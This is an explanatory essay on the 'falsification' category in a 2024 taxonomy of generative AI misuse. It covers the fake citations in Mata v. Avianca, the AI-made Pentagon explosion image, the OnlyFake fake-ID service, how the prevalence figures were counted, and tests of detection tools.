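# Falsification of evidence as a misuse of generative AI

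## What does "falsification" mean in this taxonomy?

Falsification means presenting AI-made documents, records, objects, places or events as genuine. It is a category in a taxonomy of generative AI misuse, published in June 2024 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google.org and Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online manipulation. The researchers based the taxonomy on 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024.

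Many people had already written about how criminals or propagandists might abuse advanced AI, but the researchers thought the field still lacked a concrete picture of what abusers actually did. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024), a summary for general readers by two of the researchers, also gives a practical aim, which is to help Google and other developers design safety evaluations and protections.

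The researchers define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI in a way that may cause harm, or an attack on an AI system. The goals they list include hostile ones, such as fraud and harassment, goals they call "not inherently adversarial", such as making money or reaching a larger audience, and research that tests a system's weaknesses. A trader who fills an online shop with machine-written guidebooks can therefore misuse AI without malice. The definition excludes model errors with no discernible actor behind them, such as a chatbot giving a curious user the wrong date for a battle.

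The taxonomy has two branches. One covers attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns). The other covers the exploitation of a system's capabilities and includes ten tactics: falsification, impersonation, appropriated likeness, sockpuppeting, counterfeit, intellectual property infringement, scaling and amplification, targeting and personalisation, non-consensual intimate imagery, and child sexual abuse material. A forger does not need to attack the system, since an image generator that produces a convincing passport photograph is working as its makers intended.

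The researchers found cases with a social listening tool, which is software that scans online sources for mentions of a topic, and a keyword search of news sites and blogs. Two of them independently read the press coverage and coded which tactics the actor had used. Where the coverage allowed, they also coded who the actor was, what the actor wanted and which medium the AI tool had produced. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Each falsification label is therefore a judgement that two readers reached about a news story, and it depends on what they took "falsification" to cover.

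### Three meanings under one label

The researchers use the word in three ways, and the three do not quite coincide.

The taxonomy's table of tactics defines falsification as fabricated evidence, "incl. reports, IDs, documents". This forged evidence is typically something another person will rely on as proof, such as a payslip for a mortgage application, a medical certificate, or a driving licence for a bank's identity check. A forged payslip can work by convincing one loan officer, without showing a scene or reaching the public.

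The body of the paper instead emphasizes events, places or objects that never existed but that somebody presents as real. Examples include a photograph of a flood that never happened, a picture of a ruined temple on a hillside where no temple ever stood, and the fake 2023 image of an explosion at the Pentagon. "Evidence" could be stretched to cover the flood, because people treat photographs as proof that something happened. The temple is harder to fit in. Somebody may post it only because people like ruins, without making a claim that anyone is supposed to check.

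In their findings, the researchers also count synthetic books, news articles and website copy as falsification, along with the images that accompany the articles. This widens the category considerably, because synthetic publications can be entirely accurate. A machine-written guide to Lisbon, for example, could list every tram time and museum address correctly. It would not be a forged document or depict an imaginary event, and it could deceive buyers only by letting them assume that somebody had visited Lisbon and written about it. Elsewhere the researchers describe such articles as "fake" or "bogus", so they may have had false content in mind, but the word "synthetic" does not require it.

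Marchal and Xu's headline claim is that "falsifying evidence" and manipulating human likenesses underlie the most prevalent tactics. The category behind "falsifying evidence" includes clickbait generated in bulk to sell advertising, which few people would call evidence, as well as the forged papers and doctored photographs that most readers will picture.

All three meanings require someone to present the material as genuine, so the flood picture captioned "AI illustration" is not falsification under any of them.

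### How falsification differs from its neighbours

Suppose a builder wants a small town to pay to replace its footbridge. The builder uses an AI system to generate a safety inspection report from a nonexistent engineering firm, with load tables and photographs of cracks. This is falsification in both senses, because it forges evidence and invents a scene.

Other methods fall under different tactics in the taxonomy. If the builder clones the mayor's voice, telephones the town treasurer and orders an advance payment, the tactic is impersonation, because the builder acts as a real person. Altering a photograph to make the mayor look drunk at the bridge's anniversary is appropriated likeness, because it uses the mayor's face but nobody acts in the mayor's name. Using AI-written profiles of forty invented residents to complain about the bridge on the local forum is sockpuppeting. A copy of the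 town newspaper's website is counterfeit, because it imitates an existing brand and relies on its credibility. If the builder has a chatbot rework a local historian's book about the bridge and sells the result without permission, the tactic is intellectual property infringement. This applies even if no reader believes anything false, because the historian has lost control of the work.

The boundaries between categories are less clear in the researchers' list of strategies, which are recurring combinations of goal, tactic, use of AI and target. An AI-made image of a politician in a compromising situation shows an event that never took place, so it should qualify as an invented scene, but they list it only under appropriated likeness. They list media that give a good impression of a public figure under both appropriated likeness and falsification. It is hard to see why only the flattering media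 should count as falsification. The classification of books is similarly puzzling. A book that seems to come from a known artist falls under appropriated likeness and counterfeit, while a bogus book not attributed to anyone in particular would be falsification.

As a rough rule, falsification seems to cover fabrications that persuade on their own, as a document or a scene, while the other tactics apply when the deception relies on a real person or an existing brand. This is an inference from the entries, and the flattering portraits are an exception.

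A coder can assign several tactics to one case, although the researchers recorded only one main goal for each. If the builder's forty imaginary residents circulate the fake inspection report, the coder labels the case as both falsification and sockpuppeting. Content farming, the production of cheap articles or books in large volumes, typically combines falsification with scaling and amplification. "News hijacking", in which someone interrupts a broadcast to air AI-made material, combines falsification with sockpuppeting. There are therefore more tactic labels than cases, and a falsification label does not imply that fabrication was the only part of a case, or even the main part.

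### Invented precedents as a test of the boundary

One of the listed strategies, "shirking", does not fit the definition easily. It means generating fake documentation, such as legal filings, to automate one's own labour. The researchers class it under the goal of monetisation and profit, with falsification as its tactic. But a person who wants to avoid some work may not want to deceive anyone. Does deliberate misuse require the actor to know the material is false, or only to use the tool on purpose?

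*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, shows why the definition matters. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. The federal judge, Castel (2023), wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that "the chatbot complied by making them up." On 1 March a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the resulting brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

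Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. In April the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and on 25 April they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of these "decisions", *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, bore the names of three real judges and the docket number of an unrelated case. It began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a passenger who had missed his flight because of overbooking. Schwartz later admitted in court that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and not found it. He did not acknowledge where the cases came from until 25 May.

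Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable, but Schwartz knew of facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* did not exist and avoided confirming it. The law calls this conscious avoidance and can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after the first warnings. He also found that they had not broken the federal law against forging a judge's signature or a court's seal, because the fake opinions carried neither, and that they had not submitted the opinions for financial gain. That last finding fits poorly with the taxonomy, which places shirking under monetisation and profit.

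It makes sense, then, to classify the two filings separately. The brief of 1 March looks mostly like a model error that careless lawyers passed on. Schwartz used ChatGPT deliberately but said he did not think it could invent a case. Castel noted that the failed search for *Varghese* may have come before this filing, which would weaken the excuse. The affidavit of 25 April is much closer to falsification in the sense of forged evidence, because lawyers presented AI-made documents to a court as copies of real decisions after their opponent and the judge had both questioned them.

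The definition is better read narrowly, so that the April filing belongs in the category and the March filing belongs there only if Schwartz already had good reason to doubt his cases. A literal reader could count both filings, because the exclusion covers errors with no discernible actor, and here the actors are known by name. The shirking entry also supports this reading, since saving labour requires no intent to mislead. But "deliberate" would then describe little more than typing a prompt, and anyone who trusted a chatbot too much would count as falsifying evidence.

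Other taxonomies classify these cases differently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts 499 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong. It classifies false AI material in court as both hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, and "improper use", where a user hands professional work to an AI system and fails to check the result. "Malicious use" is a separate heading. This scheme fits the March filing well, but it has no obvious place for a lawyer who begins in error and continues in bad faith. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) instead broadens misuse to include unintentional misuse. One of its examples is a child protection worker who gave a family court an AI-generated report with serious inaccuracies.

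The shirking entry may be based on *Mata*, but it gives "legal filings" as its example and names no lawsuit. *Mata* fits that description and falls within the study period, but so does an incident that Li and colleagues cite, in which Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, put fake cases from Google's chatbot Bard into a filing. Cohen said that this was an accident.

Courts do not always need to settle intent before they act. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The AI trap*, a law firm's commentary, describes a Canadian case in which the court found that a lawyer had not intended to deceive with fake citations, but still ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's extra costs of investigating them. Since June 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) has required everyone who signs a court filing in the state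 to represent that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A rule in the New York Unified Court System's notice *Effective June 1, 2026* (2026) requires lawyers who draft with AI to make sure their papers contain no fictitious cases.

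## What was fabricated, and what happened?

When a lawyer invents a precedent, the opposing side has every reason to look it up, but most of the other fabrications in the category reached people who had no such reason to check. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the full paper behind the taxonomy, often gives no more than a line and the title of a press report for a case, so the evidence of harm is much better for some cases than for others.

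### Invented events

The best documented fake picture is of an explosion at the Pentagon. On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts posted an image of black smoke beside a large office building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The image spread widely just after the US stock market opened at 9:30, according to the Associated Press fact-check *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023). The Russian state outlet RT shared "reports of an explosion" with its more than three million followers, and an account posing as Bloomberg News, with a blue check mark, shared them too. The mark had once meant that Twitter had confirmed an account holder's identity, but by then anyone could get one by paying for a monthly subscription, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon*.

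Investment websites and accounts popular with day traders repeated the claim. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly fell by about 0.3%, while gold and US Treasury bonds, which investors tend to buy when they are frightened, began to rise. The Arlington County fire department and the Pentagon's police force then announced on Twitter that there had been no explosion and no danger to the public. Stocks recovered, RT deleted its post and Twitter suspended the fake Bloomberg account. By then, other users were posting similar pictures of an explosion at the White House.

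It is less clear how much of this the picture caused. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a newsletter on financial markets, told Marcelo that many such price moves come from automated trading, in which software turns headlines into trades within milliseconds. Such software responds to words, so a typed rumour from a convincing Bloomberg account might have moved prices almost as much. The image probably did more to persuade the people who repeated the rumour. In the taxonomy's terms, the hoax was falsification, but it also relied a good deal on Bloomberg's name.

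Neither news report identifies who made the image or why. Marchal and colleagues place pictures of "fake crisis events" under the goal of opinion manipulation. They also define a goal of market manipulation, which would fit if the maker was trying to profit from the dip. They call their reading of motives in general "an educated guess", and the motive here can hardly be more than guessed at because the maker is unknown.

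The claim that AI made the picture is also an inference, because nobody produced the original file or the prompt. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to grass and concrete that faded into each other, an irregular fence, and a black pole that rose from the pavement but was also part of the fence. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public sources, noticed that the fence merged into the crowd barriers. Image generators in 2023 often made mistakes like these, so the inference is reasonable. Farid also observed that the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon, and Waters that no witness had posted another picture, but a forgery made by hand in Photoshop would have had the same two problems. The evidence that no explosion took place is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI made the picture.

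The Pentagon hoax was unusually easy to refute because it consisted of a single claim about a known building, which the local fire department could check. Pictures linked to a real war are harder to refute. Marchal and colleagues illustrate falsification in their table of tactics with a report that people were sharing AI-generated images in relation to the Israel-Hamas conflict. Much of the suffering that such images might show was real, so proving that one picture is synthetic does not prove that nothing like it happened. People who shared it in sympathy may not care much that it is fake.

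Analysts at the time thought that AI images were peripheral to false information about the war. People could mislead others more easily by putting a new caption on genuine footage from an older conflict. Marchal and Xu conceded a similar point about misuse generally in August 2024. They did not directly compare the cases in their dataset with older methods such as image editing, and anecdotal evidence suggested that those methods were still more common. The table's use of the war as an example shows that AI images circulated there, but not that they changed what many people believed.

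The Hawaii case also started from a real disaster, the wildfires of August 2023. Chinese accounts spread posts that blamed the fires on a secret American "weather weapon" and illustrated the claim with apparently AI-generated photographs. Marchal and colleagues cite the episode as an example of state-sponsored actors using emotionally charged images. The deception lay mostly in the caption, because even an authentic photograph of a burning hillside could not have shown what started the fire. The synthetic pictures made the posts more dramatic but added little evidence for the claim. The paper does not report how many Americans saw the posts or believed them.

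The same passage of the paper covers campaign advertising. Party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand used AI images of urban decay, homelessness and insecurity, and one Republican advertisement showed national parks turned into migrant tent cities. Such a scene misleads viewers who take it for a photograph, but others may see it as an exaggerated warning about what the other party would do, like those campaigns made with actors and paint long before AI. Whether the advertisement counts as falsification depends on how the campaign presented it, which the paper does not discuss for each image.

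### Invented news and books

In Philadelphia, consultants working for the sheriff's team used generative AI to fabricate favourable news stories, and the campaign posted them on its website as part of her record. The campaign took the stories down after local news organisations could not find them in their archives. Marchal and colleagues treat the case as "image cultivation", the undisclosed use of AI to make a public figure look good.

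Of the cases in this group, the sheriff's stories come closest to forged evidence in the ordinary sense. Voters are supposed to read a news story as the judgement of somebody who does not work for the candidate, and the consultants invented that independence. The stories were also vulnerable to checking, because a real news story should be in an archive. There is no evidence that they won her any votes.

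In the paper's other main example of image cultivation, the staff of an Argentine presidential candidate used AI to show him as a soldier in battle and in the style of Soviet propaganda posters. Few voters would mistake a Soviet-style poster for a record of a real event. The researchers object to both cases because the campaigns did not properly disclose their use of AI. That complaint is fair, but only the sheriff's stories depended on readers believing something false.

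Content farming involves far more text and much more modest aims. According to Marchal and colleagues, private users, mainly, and some small companies produced low-quality articles, books and product advertisements for sites such as Amazon and Etsy to cut costs and collect advertising revenue. Some also published bogus news articles in bulk to raise their websites' search rankings. The paper cites press reports, including one on AI-generated travel guidebooks and another on the spread of AI-generated news websites.

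Someone who buys a fake guidebook loses money, and may discover the fraud only on arriving at a restaurant that closed years ago. A reader of a junk news site usually pays nothing, but loses time and sometimes comes away with a false belief. The site's money comes from advertisers, who may not know where their advertisements appear. Such schemes last partly because a single purchase or visit does little damage, and few buyers will pursue a stranger over the price of a paperback. Marchal and colleagues worry more that the combined effect could make people sceptical of everything online and leave them with too much to verify. They do not measure this risk.

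States use the same method for influence. According to the paper, state-sponsored actors run content farms to flood public discussion with false or misleading material. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, described an OpenAI report on a later operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian team of military bloggers. Users connected with the team had ChatGPT write posts and articles praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, and they also used Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They asked ChatGPT for reader comments to accompany an article accusing Germany of building a network of influence in Moldova. One of the most popular ChatGPT-written posts on Rybar's X account received 150,000 views.

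Content farmers in 2023 typically wanted clicks on an article, whereas Rybar's users asked the same chatbot for both an article and comments that simulated a public response to it. The comments add sockpuppeting to the falsification at almost no extra cost. The 150,000 views are weak evidence of persuasion, however, since Rybar's account had its own followers, many of whom presumably agreed with it already.

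News hijacking finds an audience differently, by putting the fabrication on a channel that viewers already trust and where they expect the news. Marchal and colleagues give no audience figures and don't document anyone who was deceived. The strategy also doesn't fit well with their general finding that most misuse needs little technical skill, because someone has to break into the broadcast, even if making the synthetic bulletin is easy.

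### Forged identity documents

Online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers for a photograph or scan of an identity document to comply with "know your customer" rules, which exist largely to prevent money laundering. A forger doesn't need to make a physical card to pass such a check.

In early February 2024, the technology news site 404 Media exposed OnlyFake, a service that sold pictures of fake documents for about $15 each. *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* describes how 404 Media's reporters ordered a Californian driving licence with details they chose, and received a picture of the card apparently lying on a fluffy carpet. They then used another OnlyFake picture to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This is one of the few cases in the category where someone observed a fabrication deceive its intended target,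 although the deceivers were journalists using a test account.

OnlyFake is probably the case behind the taxonomy's "forgery" entry, which reads "Forge documents to bypass identity verification" and names no service, though this is unconfirmed. The OnlyFake story appeared about a month before the researchers stopped collecting reports, and 404 Media noted in its article on the paper that the dataset included several of its pieces. Marchal and colleagues assigned falsification to only one case of scam and fraud, so the entry seems to be based on a single incident.

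OnlyFake may not belong in a study of generative AI. The phrase "neural networks" came from the site's own advertising. The site's Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026, and the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, did not mention AI. But Law360's report on the sentencing, *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, called the site "artificial intelligence-driven".

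Nazarenko gave his own account in an interview with Cox (2026), *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He began by editing passports by hand at his grandfather's flat, and a single good fake could take up to a week. He then made reusable templates, then a website that automatically filled them in with the personal details customers supplied. He added generative AI later, once it had become mainstream. According to Antipov (2026), in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian-language summary of the interview, the team used it to generate faces and backgrounds to make the pictures look real.

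An outside investigation, *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), reached much the same view. It traced the business through years of forum posts and found little evidence that AI created the documents themselves. AI seemed to supply portraits and signatures, and Indra called the talk of AI "a marketing hook more than anything else". The investigation was for Resistant AI, which sells software for detecting document fraud. Such a company has some interest in making forgers sound formidable, so its scepticism carries extra weight. The sources agree that AI made the faces but disagree about whether it also made backgrounds or signatures.

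OnlyFake was thus an automated template business with some generative AI added. Prosecutors said customers used the site to generate at least about 10,000 fake documents between roughly 2021 and 2024, a period that begins before Nazarenko added AI. It would therefore be wrong to describe all 10,000 as products of generative AI, and nobody has published a count of those that contained AI-made material.

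The total may be too low. At $15 apiece, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, or less with the site's discounts on bulk orders of up to 1,000. Yet Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described as the proceeds of the site's activity. Either the site sold many more documents than the minimum in the announcement, or much of its money came from other products, such as the templates.

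The documented harm is mostly what buyers could do with the fakes. Prosecutors said the fakes allowed people to get around identity checks and launder money, but they named no victim or sum lost in their announcement. The most specific allegation came from a United Nations panel of experts. According to Antipov, the panel wrote to OnlyFake in February 2024 that North Korean IT workers had used OnlyFake's passports and driving licences to register on freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment systems, so that they could take jobs under false names. Nazarenko refused to give the panel the information it wanted.

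OnlyFake went offline after 404 Media's investigation, and Nazarenko, expecting arrest, destroyed his laptop. But from May 2024, FBI agents were able to buy fake American passports, driving licences and a Social Security card through the site. Nazarenko had been withdrawing his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Romanian authorities detained him, and he arrived in the United States in September 2025 to face charges.

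He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody. Immigration authorities then held him for two more months before deporting him in August.

In the interview, Nazarenko admitted that he used to justify the sales by telling himself that buyers were responsible. The taxonomy gives that excuse a little support, since the buyer usually presented the fake passport as genuine. Nazarenko was still charged with conspiracy for supplying them. The charge has not ended the market. Cox reports that OnlyFake inspired imitators and that the FBI has since shut down some of its competitors.

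## How common is it, and how reliable is the count?

Marchal and colleagues counted incidents reported in the press, so one fake picture counts as much as a site that mass-produces fake passports. OnlyFake's customers generated at least about 10,000 documents, but the site probably appears in the taxonomy's figures as a single case. The figures show which kinds of misuse journalists noticed in 2023 and early 2024, not how many fakes existed.

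### What the 12% measures

Marchal and colleagues report that falsification accounts for 12% of reported cases, which would be about 23 of the 191 cases in their dataset. But their table of tactics by goal contains 29 falsification labels out of 249, or 11.6%. Each of the 29 probably belongs to a different case, because a coder would have little reason to give one case the same label twice. If so, falsification occurred in about 15% of cases.

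The published 12% therefore looks like a share of labels, an inference that the researchers' other percentages support. They write that 27% of reported cases aimed to influence opinion, 21% to make money and 18% to defraud, which match the shares of labels in the same table (66, 51 and 45 out of 249). Their 13% for scaling and amplification is slightly off, since 34 out of 249 labels is 13.7%, which rounds to 14%. But the share of cases would be about 18%, so labels are still the better fit.

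| Tactic | Labels | Share of 249 labels | Share of 191 cases, if each label is a separate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22.1% | 28.8% |
| Scaling and amplification | 34 | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Falsification | 29 | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 22 | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 8.0% | 10.5% |

The difference matters more for the goals, because a case with three tactics counts three times towards its goal. Readers therefore can't calculate from the table what share of cases aimed to influence opinion.

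Falsification ranks fourth, yet the headline finding is that manipulating human likeness and falsifying evidence "underlie the most prevalent tactics". The four likeness tactics cited in support (impersonation, sockpuppeting, appropriated likeness and intimate imagery) have 128 labels between them, more than four times as many as falsification. The headline finding also omits scaling and amplification, which has more labels than falsification. It is reasonable to leave scaling out, because it is a way of spreading material and usually accompanies some other tactic, and falsification would then rank third.

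Falsification's exact rank means little. Its count differs from sockpuppeting's by only two labels, and the boundary between falsification and appropriated likeness is loose enough that another pair of coders could easily have classified more than two cases differently.

### What the 29 labels contain

Of the 29 labels, 14 belong to cases of opinion manipulation and nine to cases of monetisation and profit, so nearly four in five concern politics or content-farm-style money-making. Of the rest, two come from research, two from cases with an unclear goal, one from fraud and one from hate.

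At most one labelled case involves forged papers used for fraud, the plainest sense of "falsifying evidence". Fraud was common in the dataset of news reports, with 45 labels, but 22 of those were for impersonation. A broader definition would include fake legal filings, which the researchers put under profit, but the table doesn't show how many of the nine profit labels were for such filings.

The researchers also recorded which media each tactic involved, linking falsification with images 16 times, text 12 times, audio four times and video twice. That makes 34 links for 29 labels, so some cases used more than one medium, as a fake article with a synthetic picture would. Video was probably rare because convincing video generators were not yet widely available.

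The researchers do not seem to have fully reconciled their tables. Their list of strategies includes bogus news articles that raise a website's search ranking. It places these under the goal of reach and names falsification as one of the tactics, but the table of counts has no falsification label under reach. Perhaps they recoded a case and forgot to change the other table. Adding or removing one label would hardly affect the 12%, but it would double the figure for fraud or reduce it to zero. The table of counts also has no column for market manipulation, although the researchers define it as a goal, so they evidently did not assign the Pentagon hoax to it.

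### Who gets into the sample

The 191 cases are not a random sample of all misuse. Even if they were, the 15% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Some of the likely errors would make the figure too high, and others would make it too low.

Journalists have nothing to report when a forged payslip goes undetected. A lender who catches one may not know or care whether the forger used an image generator or Photoshop. In their manual search, Marchal and colleagues looked for articles that combined a term such as "deepfake" or "generative AI" with a term such as "fake" or "misuse", so they could have missed a report of document fraud that did not mention AI. A fake picture of an explosion, on the other hand, gets into the news because it spreads. The researchers acknowledge that covert operations may go unreported, and that likeness manipulation and falsification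 may seem prevalent simply because they attract more press attention. They would like companies to share anonymised records of misuse, as US airlines do with safety data.

The coding adds some uncertainty. The researchers published no agreement rate, so readers cannot tell how often the two coders disagreed, which matters for a category as loose as falsification. The breakdown by goal is even less reliable because it depends on guesses about motive from press coverage.

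The dataset also doesn't include fakes made without AI, so it can't show whether generative AI increased the amount of falsification or mostly replaced older tools. Marchal and Xu judged that the older tools were still more widely used, but they based this only on anecdotes.

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence on that question, at least for images. Trained raters classified the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. AI-generated images made up a very small share of altered or invented pictures until early 2023, then rose quickly, and by the end of the study were nearly as common as ordinary Photoshop-style edits. But false context, such as an old photograph with a new caption, remained more common than altered and invented images combined. The raters recorded AI only where the fact-checker had mentioned it, so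 the true share of AI images may have been somewhat higher.

Dufour and colleagues also tracked fake official documents, which are closer to what people usually mean by forged evidence. They found these "surprisingly common" and apparently increasing, with spikes after COVID-19 tests and vaccines were introduced. Those spikes came before image generators were in general use, so forgers were making the documents by other means.

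In the same study, Dufour and colleagues calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI images, it rose sharply in early 2023, around the time that a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and then fell back to about the level of ordinary edits. Marchal and colleagues' dataset starts in January 2023, so if reporters focused on viral AI images as much as fact-checkers did, these images are overrepresented in its early months.

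### Incident databases

Several organisations now keep running lists of AI incidents, but these may not be a reliable way to update the 12%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses language models to catalogue more than 17,000 incidents from the news. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, has more than 1,600. Since the two cover roughly the same subject, the tenfold gap must largely reflect differences in how they collect and define incidents.

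Individual entries can also mislead. The OECD monitor's page on the Pentagon hoax, *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash*, reports a large fall in American share prices and losses in the millions. The S&P 500 actually fell by about 0.3% and soon recovered. Some sellers may have lost money, but a dip of that size is not a crash. The page labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official views. But the entry still counts as an incident with realised harm to property because of the supposed market disruption and losses, so anyone who adds up economically harmful incidents will include it.

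Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025, and classified 81 of them (61%) as misuse. This share can't be compared with the 12% from Marchal and colleagues' dataset, which contains only misuse, because Huwyler's total also includes model errors and other failures. He has no category for falsification, and puts deepfakes and disinformation under misuse but invented sources under unreliable outputs. The paper is also inconsistent about its main result, since its methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases, not misuse, as the most common failures.

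Rowe and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the press. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as being about harms from AI. When they checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand, about 70% were about such harms. The method finds complaints that never reach a newspaper, but it counts posts, including posts about fears, and Reddit users are not typical of the public. It would also miss most successful forgeries, since people do not complain about deceptions they have not noticed.

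### What fact-checkers counted in 2025 and 2026

The most regular recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checking organisations. In December 2025, 252 of the network's 1,605 fact-checks concerned material created or manipulated with AI, about 16% and a record at the time (EDMO, 2026). The share rose again in January, then fell three points to 17% in February, or 211 of 1,253 (EDMO, *Disinformation Uses the Olympics to Spread Anti-Ukrainian False News*, 2026). The Portuguese broadcaster RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026) describes a decline in April and May and a new rise in June and July. The July figure was 253 of 1,397, or 18% (Jornal Económico, *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar*, 2026).

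These percentages can't be compared with the 12% to measure growth in falsification. Marchal and colleagues measured the share of AI misuse that was falsification, while EDMO measures the share of fact-checks that involve AI. EDMO's AI category also mixes several of the taxonomy's tactics. February's examples included a video of an invented event, in which "immigrant schoolchildren" harassed a teacher in France, and pictures of politicians with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which would probably count as appropriated likeness under the taxonomy.

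The monthly changes should also be treated with caution. EDMO sends a questionnaire to 55 organisations, its coordinator said in an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body, but only 32 answered for February and 30 for July. What fact-checkers check also depends on the news. In March 2026, 39% of all the network's fact-checks were about the war between Israel, the United States and Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026). A surge in old war footage with new captions could lower the AI share even if the number of AI fakes stayed the same. The totals also count articles, so a viral fake that ten organisations debunk may well count ten times.

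Still, these organisations now routinely check AI fakes, some of which spread widely. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe from its latest monthly survey. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another of misleading or AI-generated scenes of Ukrainians being taken to the front by force. EDMO describes the other three as misleading, without mentioning AI.

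A Brazilian survey points to growth over a longer period. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa examined 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. Of the disinformation cases involving AI, 81.2% dated from January 2024 to March 2026, almost all of which falls after Marchal and colleagues stopped collecting data. The percentage shows when AI cases appeared but not how many were falsification. Fact-checkers had also gotten better at looking for AI by then.

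In Britain, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of what the charity checks is AI-generated false content. It can be unclear, though, whether AI was involved. In a related study, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) analysed 112 Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that raised the possibility of AI. The fact-checkers were unequivocal that AI was involved in only 33 of them, and said "almost certainly" or similar in another 13. In the remaining 66, they used weaker words, such as "likely" or "possible", or did not assess the matter directly. A count of only the more certain cases could therefore be less than half the size of one that includes every possible case.

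Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues come closest to testing the taxonomy's ranking on newer material. Most of their sample was political, and the two main formats among those items were synthetic video or audio of prominent figures announcing nonexistent policies, which was the most common, and invented situations and events. This agrees with the earlier finding that likeness manipulation is more common than falsification, but they give no separate totals and their sample excludes most of what the taxonomy covers. They also judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them.

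Fact-checkers mostly see what circulates in public. A landlord who receives a fake payslip has no reason to send it to Full Fact, and a bank that accepts a fake passport doesn't know it has anything to report. To count AI-forged documents, banks, insurers and landlords would have to record each forgery they detect and how it was made. The OnlyFake case suggests this would be hard, because even its creator and the people who investigated it disagree about which parts of its documents came from AI.

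## Which countermeasures work?

Marchal and colleagues did not expect any single measure to stop falsification. They discussed software that detects AI-made material, watermarks, safeguards inside the models and public warnings, and wrote that detection and watermarking offered promise but were "far from panaceas". Later tests support that caution. Detectors now catch a useful share of the fake pictures that circulate online, but they do worse on documents and on photographs with one small edit, which are closer to what people usually mean by forged evidence.

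### Detection by software and by eye

Developers usually train a detector on real and AI-made images until it picks up traces that generators leave, such as irregularities in fine texture. The detector gives each new image a score, and the user treats anything above a threshold as fake. General-purpose AI models that accept images can also detect fakes, partly by reasoning about what a picture shows.

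*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers classified an image as fake only if they had specific evidence, such as the creator's admission or a published investigation. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted as genuine, so guessing would give 50%.

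| System | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
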